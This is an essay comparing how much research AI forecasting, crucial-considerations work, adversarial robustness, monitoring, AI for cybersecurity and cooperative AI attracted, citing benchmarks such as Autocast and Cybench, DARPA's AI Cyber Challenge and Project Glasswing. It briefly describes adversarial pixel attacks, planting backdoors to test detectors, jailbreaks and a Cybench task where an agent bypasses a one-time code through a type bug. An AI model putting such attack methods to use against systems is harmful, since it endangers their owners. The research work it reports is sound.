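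The paper tested the Brier score, the measure that most forecasting research uses, though it didn't test a forecasting benchmark. On a set of exam-style questions, language models' Brier scores correlated 95.5% with their accuracy, while their calibration error correlated only 20.1%. Image classifiers gave similar results.

The difference arises because the Brier score combines two things:

Brier score = calibration error + remaining uncertainty

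The first term measures calibration. The second is small when the forecaster can separate likely events from unlikely ones, as when a rain forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones.

A more capable model usually has more knowledge, so its Brier score improves by default. Calibration doesn't reliably improve with capability, which makes it the more promising target for safety research. For example, one of Autocast's two news-reading systems was much better calibrated than the other, although their combined scores were almost the same.

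But calibration alone wouldn't achieve the 2021 agenda's goal. A system that gave every border dispute a 2% chance of war could be perfectly calibrated and never warn a cabinet about the dangerous one. Identifying that dispute requires knowledge and judgement, which are the abilities most likely to improve with general progress in AI.

Other safety research has the same difficulty. Ren and colleagues found that some older robustness benchmarks also correlated with capability, at 81.5% for one set of deliberately difficult language questions and 97.9% for a set of hard photographs. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, correlated negatively with capability. Because the results for robustness vary by benchmark, it would be too simple to say that robustness research passes this test and forecasting fails it.

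### Where better models forecast worse

General progress makes forecasts worse in one case, and this is the strongest evidence that forecasting needs its own safety research. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied trends that accelerate and may then suddenly reverse, such as epidemics and housing bubbles. They gave about 30 models the early part of each series as unlabelled numbers and asked for a range of likely future values.

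In the table, a positive number means that more capable models gave better forecasts, and a negative number means that they gave worse ones.

| Series | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Simulated steady growth, then a crash | +0.61 |
| Simulated epidemic | −0.62 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
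| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

More capable models were better at recognising accelerating growth, and they extended it further. When the growth stopped, their high-end estimates were far too high. Crashes alone didn't cause the problem, since the more capable models did better than the others when the growth before a crash had been steady.

A yes-or-no question can hide this error. Suppose a disease is causing 1,000 cases a week, and two models each give an 80% chance that weekly cases will exceed 2,000 in two months. Cases fall to 300 instead. Both models have a Brier score of 0.64. But one model's high-end estimate was 5,000 cases and the other's was 500,000, and only the second might have led a government to close the country.

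Merrill and colleagues therefore used a score that in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. In the Freeciv game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the distant future but worse on this score.

Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases, reversing the pattern for COVID-19, but it made no difference for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, giving a central estimate about seven million times too high.

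A method that fixed this would easily pass the safety test, because it would have to go against the general trend. It would also help with the kinds of crisis the agenda had in mind. But a forecast that scores worse on average isn't always worse for making a decision. In the measles data, the more capable models gave high-end estimates that were closer to the actual peaks, and lost points mainly in ordinary seasons. A health ministry that cares most about having enough hospital beds in a bad year might prefer their forecasts.

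### Does forecasting research speed up AI?

A correlation between forecasting and general ability shows that general progress helps forecasting, but not that forecasting research helps general progress. Similarly, vocabulary is a good indicator of a child's reading ability, but teaching the child a list of rare words might do little for their reading.

Much of the work in the strand supports the claim that it is engineering. For example, a program can search for news, generate several forecasts with an existing model and average them without changing the model's parameters. Metaculus estimates that this improves accuracy by about as much as nine months of model progress.

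The claim is weaker for the search and reasoning parts of such a program, because someone could use them for other research with few changes. It is weaker still for training. One popular idea is to have AI systems write huge numbers of forecasting questions and train models on the results. A model that learns to weigh conflicting evidence about ceasefires in this way may also become better at weighing evidence about chemistry.

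AI developers now have their own reasons to work on forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute describes forecasting as a "powerful testbed" for models' reasoning, and its July 2026 results included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If forecasting research contributes to general AI progress, safety researchers now account for only a small part of that contribution.

This is also a reason to doubt the stricter rule. A small team building a forecasting tool for governments would probably speed up AI very little, if at all. If the tool had even a modest chance of preventing a war, it would be a mistake not to build it because it might bring forward more capable models by a day. The ordinary test allows such tradeoffs in principle, but applying it requires a measure of safety, and a Brier score doesn't measure whether a war became less likely.

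### Who gets the forecast, and when

Some supporters of the strand think the test measures the wrong thing. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues for speeding up AI's ability to understand the world relative to its ability to build new technology. He counts forecasting, policy analysis and philosophy as understanding, and coding, biological research and AI research as building.

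The argument is that many catastrophes would be "unforced errors". Hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over or humanity to die out, but leaders may underestimate the danger. Finnveden estimates that the risk of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that people who understood the risk could act on it together.

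It is uncertain whether anyone can speed up understanding without also speeding up building. The essay gives some reasons to think this is possible. Builders usually find out quickly whether something works and can often rely on precise mathematical models. Forecasters have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias, so different methods might help with building and forecasting. But Epoch AI's correlations suggest that AI systems' abilities have so far tended to improve together, even across quite different subjects.

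The argument about timing doesn't depend on separating safety from capabilities. Suppose a government starts using an existing forecasting system in 2027 instead of 2030, and the system warns it about a crisis in 2028. Nobody has improved the model, so the test shows no gain in safety and no capabilities externality. Yet adopting the system three years earlier could be the most valuable thing anyone did with it.

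*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* makes a similar argument in its section on accidents. It says that requiring all safety work to reduce risk directly is simplistic, and it lists leaders' awareness and prudence among the indirect causes of safety. The test later in the paper requires measured gains on a safety metric. A project that improved a cabinet's judgement would fit the paper's account of how accidents happen, but its gains would be hard to measure that way.

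Finnveden wanted AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same time, so they could check one another. He also saw an advantage in starting early, because people are more willing to accept a truth-finding method before they know it will contradict them.

The essay's main concern about technical work was that general progress or commercial investment would soon overtake it. It advised people to "avoid building stuff that others will build better". In 2024, work on forecasting benchmarks and automatic question-writing was still consistent with that advice. Start-ups and trading firms now build many of the best forecasters, so the same advice is a reason to help institutions use them instead. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, goes further, predicting that anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong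 tools quickly.

### When a better forecast causes a war

Better forecasts would help people avoid disasters, but they would also help an aggressor choose when to invade or a terrorist choose a target. The case for speeding up forecasting tools assumes that they will mostly be used to avoid disasters. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* deals with the same problem in cybersecurity by limiting the research to clearly defensive tools, such as programs that detect threats. It sets no such limit on forecasting, and it is hard to see what one would look like, since a forecast that a city's defences will hold for only three days is equally useful to both armies.

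Suppose that two countries are arguing over territory worth 100 to each of them, and that a war would cost each country 15. Both think they have an even chance of winning. Each then values going to war at

0.50 × 100 − 15 = 35

They can avoid a war by agreeing on any division that gives both at least 35. Now one country secretly gets an excellent forecasting system and learns from it that its real chance of winning is 85%. War is now worth 0.85 × 100 − 15 = 70 to that country, so it demands at least 70. The other country still thinks its chances are even and won't accept less than 35. Their minimum demands add up to 105, but there is only 100 to divide.

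Giving accurate information to only one side has made a peaceful agreement impossible. If both countries saw and believed the forecast, the weaker one would value a war at 0.15 × 100 − 15 = 0, and they could agree again. The weaker country would get less than before, but neither would gain by fighting. In a dispute where both countries were overconfident, better forecasts could prevent a war.

The example supports Finnveden's view that rivals should get these tools at similar times. It also shows that this condition is hard to meet, because the weaker country has to trust a forecast that it will lose, and it may suspect that the stronger country has influenced the system.

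Traders are a smaller worry. Their profits come largely at the expense of other traders, and their bets can make market prices more informative for everyone else. Traders also weaken the case for withholding forecasting tools. Good forecasts are already on sale for a few dollars, so a safety researcher who declines to build a forecaster no longer keeps one from an aggressor. The researcher can still affect whether more cautious institutions also have one.

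### Did the test put anyone off?

There is little sign that the test discouraged forecasting work. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Forethought mentions anyone who gave up a forecasting project because it might advance general capabilities. This isn't strong evidence, since people rarely announce the projects they decide against. But what Hendrycks and his colleagues did next also suggests that the test wasn't a great obstacle.

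Hendrycks published both the test and the Autocast benchmark in June 2022. In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety released its forecasting bot, FiveThirtyNine, with Hendrycks again a co-author. Two months earlier, *Safetywashing* had criticised "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team released it. FiveThirtyNine is open to the same criticism, since a start-up could have released an almost identical bot as an ordinary product.

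Some funders weren't deterred either. Forethought notes that Open Philanthropy paid FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting. The closest thing to a deterrent was probably the US National Science Foundation's rule against funding projects that improved safety mainly by raising ordinary measures of performance, but the rule alone doesn't show that anyone had a forecasting project to submit.

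## Why did other safety problems draw more work?

Robustness, monitoring and AI for cybersecurity probably drew more work than epistemics mainly because companies needed the results and researchers could score them easily. The same advantages help explain why, within epistemics, forecasting grew faster than the search for crucial considerations. The focus of epistemics work on something outside the model seems to matter less, because cybersecurity work shares that focus and still grew a great deal.

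There are at least six plausible explanations for the difference:

- Researchers can't advance the strand by measuring or changing a single model.
- It lacks a cheap score that they can calculate again and again.
- Nobody pays for the results, and nobody suffers quickly without them.
- The work takes skills and access that ML researchers lack.
- Models were too weak for it before about 2023.
- The work went on under other names, in fields such as political science and human-computer interaction.

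Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the best test is to look at related problems that share only some of the strand's disadvantages. The closest is ML for cybersecurity, which appeared in the same section of the 2021 agenda and also started small. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* noted "very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity".

### How robustness and monitoring got ahead

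An experiment on adversarial robustness needs little more than a computer and a public set of pictures. The researcher takes a trained classifier, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier may now mistake a panda for a gibbon. The researcher scores the classifier by its accuracy on the altered pictures. Other researchers then train a classifier to resist the attack, someone finds a new attack that defeats it, and each round leads to more papers.

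Beginners could work on robustness with tiny models. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, an old and very simple dataset of handwritten digits.

Researchers who work on monitoring can make their own test cases, so they know the right answers. To test an anomaly detector, they train a model on one set of pictures and then mix in pictures from another set. To test a backdoor detector, they hide a backdoor in a model. Researchers who work on forecasting can't create test cases this way for events such as wars.

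Companies also had commercial reasons to work on some of these problems. A carmaker can't sell a self-driving car that fails on unusual roads, and Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that Tesla was working on this with "petabytes of task-specific data" and still hadn't solved it. They thought opacity limited the commercial value of neural networks in fields such as medicine, where people worry about human oversight. This gave companies a reason to pay for research on how models work internally.

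How easily researchers could compete in public is a better explanation for the amount of work on adversarial robustness than commercial need. Training image classifiers to resist attacks made them much less accurate on ordinary pictures, so few companies can have wanted that defence in a product. Researchers still published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks and defences.

Public test sets don't guarantee that many researchers will work on a problem. Hendrycks and Woodside noted that the most cited paper on anomaly detection had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. Progress on detecting image anomalies had been even slower than on adversarial robustness, though they thought this might be because fewer people worked on the problem.

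### What the 2022 account predicted

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives a general account of why some problems attract little work. It considers a problem more tractable if researchers have measurable benchmarks and are making progress on them. It considers a problem more likely to be neglected if, for example:

- it takes skills that most researchers don't have
- it mainly helps with rare but very severe events
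- it concerns diffuse externalities, which are harms spread over many people who had no part in causing them
- it concerns the far future
- people don't think it is respectable or serious

Work on epistemics fits most of this list. A forecasting tool for a cabinet would be most valuable in a rare crisis, and its developers would need to understand how governments work. If the tool prevented a war, the millions of people who benefited would not know that it had helped them.

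The 2022 ratings gave cybersecurity three dots for tractability, epistemics two and cooperative AI one. Hendrycks and Woodside rated cybersecurity highest because it applies existing ML and "doesn't necessarily require new fundamental research". They were right to put it ahead of epistemics.

Benchmarks and steady progress can't be the only things that attract researchers. Research into the inner workings of models, which the same table calls transparency, received one dot for tractability, yet it already had a large community and plenty of funding. It later became the largest topic in the survey of safety papers at machine learning conferences.

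Benchmarks may attract people to a problem, but explaining its popularity this way also risks circular reasoning. People may have built the benchmarks because they were already interested in the problem.

### How AI for cybersecurity grew

The largest early boost came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose two-year AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. The organisers hid artificial flaws in real open-source software. Each team built a system to find and patch the flaws without human help, and a scoring program rewarded speed and accuracy.

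| Round | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) |
| Final, August 2025 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024), and the rest from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The two rounds used different challenges, so the rise isn't purely a measure of progress. But in the final the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the average cost per task was only about $152.

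According to CyberScoop, seven of the 90 teams reached the final. The competition offered $29.5 million in prizes, about 47 times as much as the Autocast forecasting competition had advertised. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models, which together were worth more than all of Autocast's advertised prizes.

Benchmarks appeared at about the same time. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. In each task, an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Models from 2024 solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours.

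That benchmark stayed useful for less than two years. By April 2026, two Claude models had solved every task in a 35-task version and Anthropic no longer found the test informative, according to *Section 3*, a set of public notes on Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers had already built a harder test from 1,507 known flaws in real software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% on it and Mythos Preview scored 83%, according to *CyberGym*, from the same notes.

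The UK's AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. According to The Decoder, the institute first estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic committed about $100 million in credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds from April to July.

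There is some evidence that this project made people safer, which finding flaws doesn't necessarily do. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US technology firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

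The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, because the number of disclosed flaws roughly tripled while the number exploited didn't change. Mosk's results suggest that defenders found and fixed many additional flaws before attackers could use them, but not that attackers had fewer successes.

Much of this work goes beyond the clearly defensive tools that the 2021 agenda proposed, and in 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika excluded automated tools for breaking into systems. A program that finds flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender. The field grew partly because people feared such attackers, and Zhang and colleagues noted that policymakers wanted to measure how capable AI hackers had become.

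### Does the work have to change a model?

Dozens of teams and several leading AI companies spent two years using AI to find flaws in other people's software. AI for cybersecurity grew this much even though researchers couldn't solve the problem by improving an AI model. This seriously weakens the explanation that improved epistemics drew less work because it can't be solved that way either.

Cybersecurity research came to focus partly on individual models, but this doesn't explain why it grew more than forecasting research. Cybench measures how well a single model can hack, and a laboratory can run it before releasing the model. Autocast did much the same for forecasting in 2022, two years before Cybench.

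The explanation fits money reserved for safety research better. The US National Science Foundation's safety programme suited projects on how AI systems behave, whereas DARPA wanted safer software. Cybersecurity could therefore grow without much help from AI safety funders.

### Cooperative AI had a method and a donor

Cooperative AI, which joined the list of systemic safety problems in 2022, has a kind of method that the epistemics strand lacks. Researchers can work on it by training AI agents directly, for example to return favours or help strangers.

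Cooperative AI also had money and a benchmark early on. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million donation. In the same year, DeepMind released Melting Pot, a set of games that test how trained agents behave among agents they did not train with. In one game, apples grow back only where the agents have left enough unpicked, so a group that picks too many ends up with nothing. The score is the tested agents' average reward.

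Hendrycks and Woodside gave the area the lowest rating for tractability. They thought it was "especially difficult" to do meaningful research on several agents making long series of decisions, and they knew of few people trying. Two years later, Delaney and colleagues found no papers from three leading AI companies on the safety of interacting AI systems.

This suggests that a suitable method, a benchmark and a generous donor aren't enough to attract AI companies. At the time, few sold products in which many AI agents dealt with each other, so they had little immediate use for the results. That has begun to change now that AI agents send emails and buy things for millions of people. If customers matter as much as they seem to, work on cooperation should grow quickly over the next few years.

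Cooperative AI is a weaker test than cybersecurity, though, because Delaney and colleagues counted only company papers. Academics may have responded more strongly to the money and the benchmark.

### How much does a cheap score help?

The best test of the scoring explanation is a comparison of the two halves of the epistemics strand, forecasting and crucial considerations. They share an origin, a purpose and intended users, but progress is easier to measure in forecasting. Forecasting had a purpose-built benchmark by 2022, while crucial considerations had none until 2025. Forecasting also attracted far more work, as one would expect if researchers favor problems they can score.

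A forecasting score is less useful than a hacking score. In one Cybench task, the agent has to get into a website protected by a username, a password and a one-time code. The website's files reveal the username and password, and a programming mistake lets the agent skip the one-time code by sending the wrong type of data. The website then displays the flag, a long string of characters. The agent scores 1 for submitting the flag and 0 for anything else. Because the agent can't guess the flag, a single success shows that it can do the task.

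A single forecast shows almost nothing. Suppose that every event in a test has an 80% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 80%, and another always says 70%. The first has a better expected Brier score by

(0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01

On any one question, however, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.08. For the expected gap to be twice the noise, the test needs

(2 × 0.08 / 0.01)² = 256 independent questions

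A researcher may need hundreds of questions to tell whether a small change improved a forecaster, and may have to wait months for the answers. Testing on past questions is faster, but it is only valid until the answers get into the forecaster's training data.

Hacking benchmarks also become less useful over time, though for a different reason. Epoch AI noted that models were close to the maximum score on many of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Researchers can replace those tests as soon as they have built harder tasks, while forecasters have to wait for more events to happen.

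The strongest evidence against this explanation is research on the inner workings of models. People kept working on it even though critics complained that it lacked metrics and that DARPA had spent tens of millions of dollars on it without getting anything solid. It is also hard to argue that benchmarks started the growth in cybersecurity, because DARPA's competition began a year before Cybench appeared, and DARPA wanted the results badly enough to pay for its own scoring system.

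The evidence therefore supports the claim that easy scoring helps a problem draw work, but researchers can manage without it if somebody wants the results enough.

### Who pays, and who gets hurt?

A company can lose money as soon as a criminal finds a flaw in its software. Many companies therefore pay outsiders who report flaws. These rewards, called bug bounties, range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to DARPA. Such companies have an obvious reason to buy a system that can do some of this work for $152 a task.

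A government with poor forecasts may go years without a crisis that tests them. If it then makes a bad decision, nobody can show that a better forecasting tool would have prevented it. Most of the harm falls on people who had no say in whether to buy the tool.

Mosk's study contains good evidence that rewards affect what researchers work on. As the firms in Project Glasswing found more flaws in their own software, outside bug hunters reported about half as many there. They reported more flaws in other firms' software instead. They may have moved because those flaws were easier to find, but bounties pay for flaws found, so easier flaws also meant better pay.

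Project Glasswing also shows how few flaws get fixed when nobody pays for the work. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and Anthropic sends them reports of flaws that its models find. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings in Anthropic's public records, with only 217 marked as fixed. Over about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number of fixes rose by 15. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

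Meanwhile, the large firms in Mosk's study were disclosing more than twice as many flaws and fixing them as fast as before. The same AI model helped both groups find flaws, but the firms employed staff to fix them and had customers who would complain if they didn't.

The contrast is probably less extreme than it looks from these numbers. VulnCheck sells security information, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argued that part of its criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures. Cornelißen added that firms such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without the fixes appearing in public records, so the total could be much higher than 217, though that doesn't help the volunteers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was also struck by how few flaws anyone had patched, and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details.

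Work on AI forecasters also grew quickly when traders and start-ups could make money from them, but little of it was meant to help political leaders in a crisis. No comparable market developed for tools that raise crucial considerations.

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, paid for work on better judgement in government through the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and REASON. But a few government programmes provide much less money, and less reliably, than an industry whose customers lose money every week. The lack of paying customers has the most support of the six explanations.

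### Skills and access

Hendrycks and Woodside gave an example of unfamiliar skills keeping researchers away from a problem. They wrote that groundbreaking work on getting AI systems to act morally would benefit from a course or two in ethics, which few ML researchers had taken. Only a handful of people worked on the problem. Similarly, someone building a tool for a foreign ministry would need to know some diplomacy.

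Most ML researchers don't know how to break into computers either, but the teams in DARPA's competition worked with people who did. Theori, which came third, combined AI researchers with security professionals, and Trail of Bits, which came second, is a security company. Millions of dollars in prizes made the missing skills fairly easy to find. This weakens the idea that unfamiliar skills held back work on improved epistemics independently of money.

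Access is a more serious problem. Anyone can download open-source software to look for flaws in it, or download old forecasting questions, but outsiders can't see the secret reports, arguments and half-formed options that a cabinet considers during a crisis. This could explain why the search for crucial considerations lagged behind forecasting, since that search depends much more on knowing what decision-makers have already thought of.

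Researchers without access to a real cabinet could use war games, or group exercises in which each member knows something the others don't. The organisers can plant a crucial fact, much as DARPA planted flaws, and see whether an AI system uncovers it. The lack of access therefore doesn't fully explain why so few people tried.

The effect of access to government records on research remains largely untested. A government could test it by publishing the full records of some old crises, including the options and evidence ministers had at each stage, and seeing whether researchers use them.

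### Were the models too weak?

Weak models are a good explanation for why forecasting drew less work in the early years. Autocast showed that the models of 2022 were far worse than human forecasters, and work on forecasting grew quickly only after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. Work on AI for cybersecurity also grew as models improved.

Weak models were an advantage for robustness research, because researchers could study a classifier's failures on slightly altered pictures. But a minister cannot use a forecaster that does barely better than chance.

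But DARPA started its competition in 2023, when models were weak, and a year later the systems still found only 37% of the planted flaws. A funder with enough at stake can pay for work before the models are ready, so weak early models can't be the whole reason for the strand's slow start.

This explanation accounts for even less after 2023, when forecasting systems improved enormously but forecasting remained a tiny part of the safety papers at the main conferences. The evidence supports the explanation for 2021–2023 but weakens it for later years.

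### Did the work go on under other names?

Part of the explanation may be that researchers were doing the strand's work without calling it AI safety. A search by subject supports this for forecasting since 2024. Hundreds of bots now compete in forecasting tournaments, and most of their developers have no reason to describe their work as safety research.

Work on crucial considerations may look scarce because other fields do it under different names, but this explanation is untested. Political scientists have long studied how leaders misjudge crises, and researchers in human-computer interaction build tools that help people make decisions. Some of this work surely fits the agenda's description, but nobody seems to have counted it. A fair count would take a random sample of papers from those fields and include every tool that suggests factors a decision-maker has missed, whatever it is called.

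The same count would have to include computer security research, because work on AI for cybersecurity is also largely done under another label. Labels can make both improved epistemics and AI for cybersecurity look smaller than they are, so they don't explain why cybersecurity attracted more work.

### What people said at the time

Few researchers have publicly explained why they chose other problems. One of the more detailed accounts is *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review of Hendrycks's course by an oil and gas engineer who was new to machine learning. The engineer agreed that humanity would benefit from better forecasting tools, but wrote, "I also fail to see the relevance of using ML to make good forecasts".

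However, the engineer had similar doubts about cybersecurity and cooperative AI, and wondered whether protecting models from hackers was part of ML safety. If most newcomers felt this way, doubts about relevance would have held back work on all three problems. Those doubts can't explain why cybersecurity grew so much more than the other two.

Woodside, who had helped create the course, added replies to parts of the review. The reply on cybersecurity was that thieves could steal a model from a responsible developer and use it irresponsibly. The review contains no reply to the doubts about forecasting. One engineer's opinion is weak evidence about a whole field, but the exchange illustrates that the danger of a stolen model is quicker to explain than the case for better forecasts.

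### How far the comparison can go

The next table compares six areas of research. "Customers" means people or companies with a strong and fairly immediate reason to pay for the results, and "public material" means data or software that any researcher can download. The last column covers all work on the subject, whatever the motive.

| Area | Improves the model itself | Cheap score | Customers | Public material | Grew a lot |
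|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner workings of models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI for cybersecurity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperative AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI forecasting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crucial considerations | No | No | No | No | No |

In all six cases, growth in work on the problem matched whether the work had customers. It matched whether there was public material in five cases, whether a score was easy to obtain in four, and whether the work improved the model in three. This is the main reason to think customers mattered most.

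Six cases are too few to isolate one cause, though. Filling in the four middle columns by coin toss would give about a 6% chance that at least one matched the last column perfectly. The real entries are also less reliable than they look, because anyone filling in the table already knows which areas grew. For example, adversarial robustness gets a "yes" for customers even though few companies wanted its main defence.

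Cooperative AI is the most doubtful case, because someone could reasonably point to its foundation and benchmark as evidence that it did grow a lot. The availability of public material would then fit all six cases, and having customers would fit only five, so the best explanation would be that researchers work on problems with material they can download.
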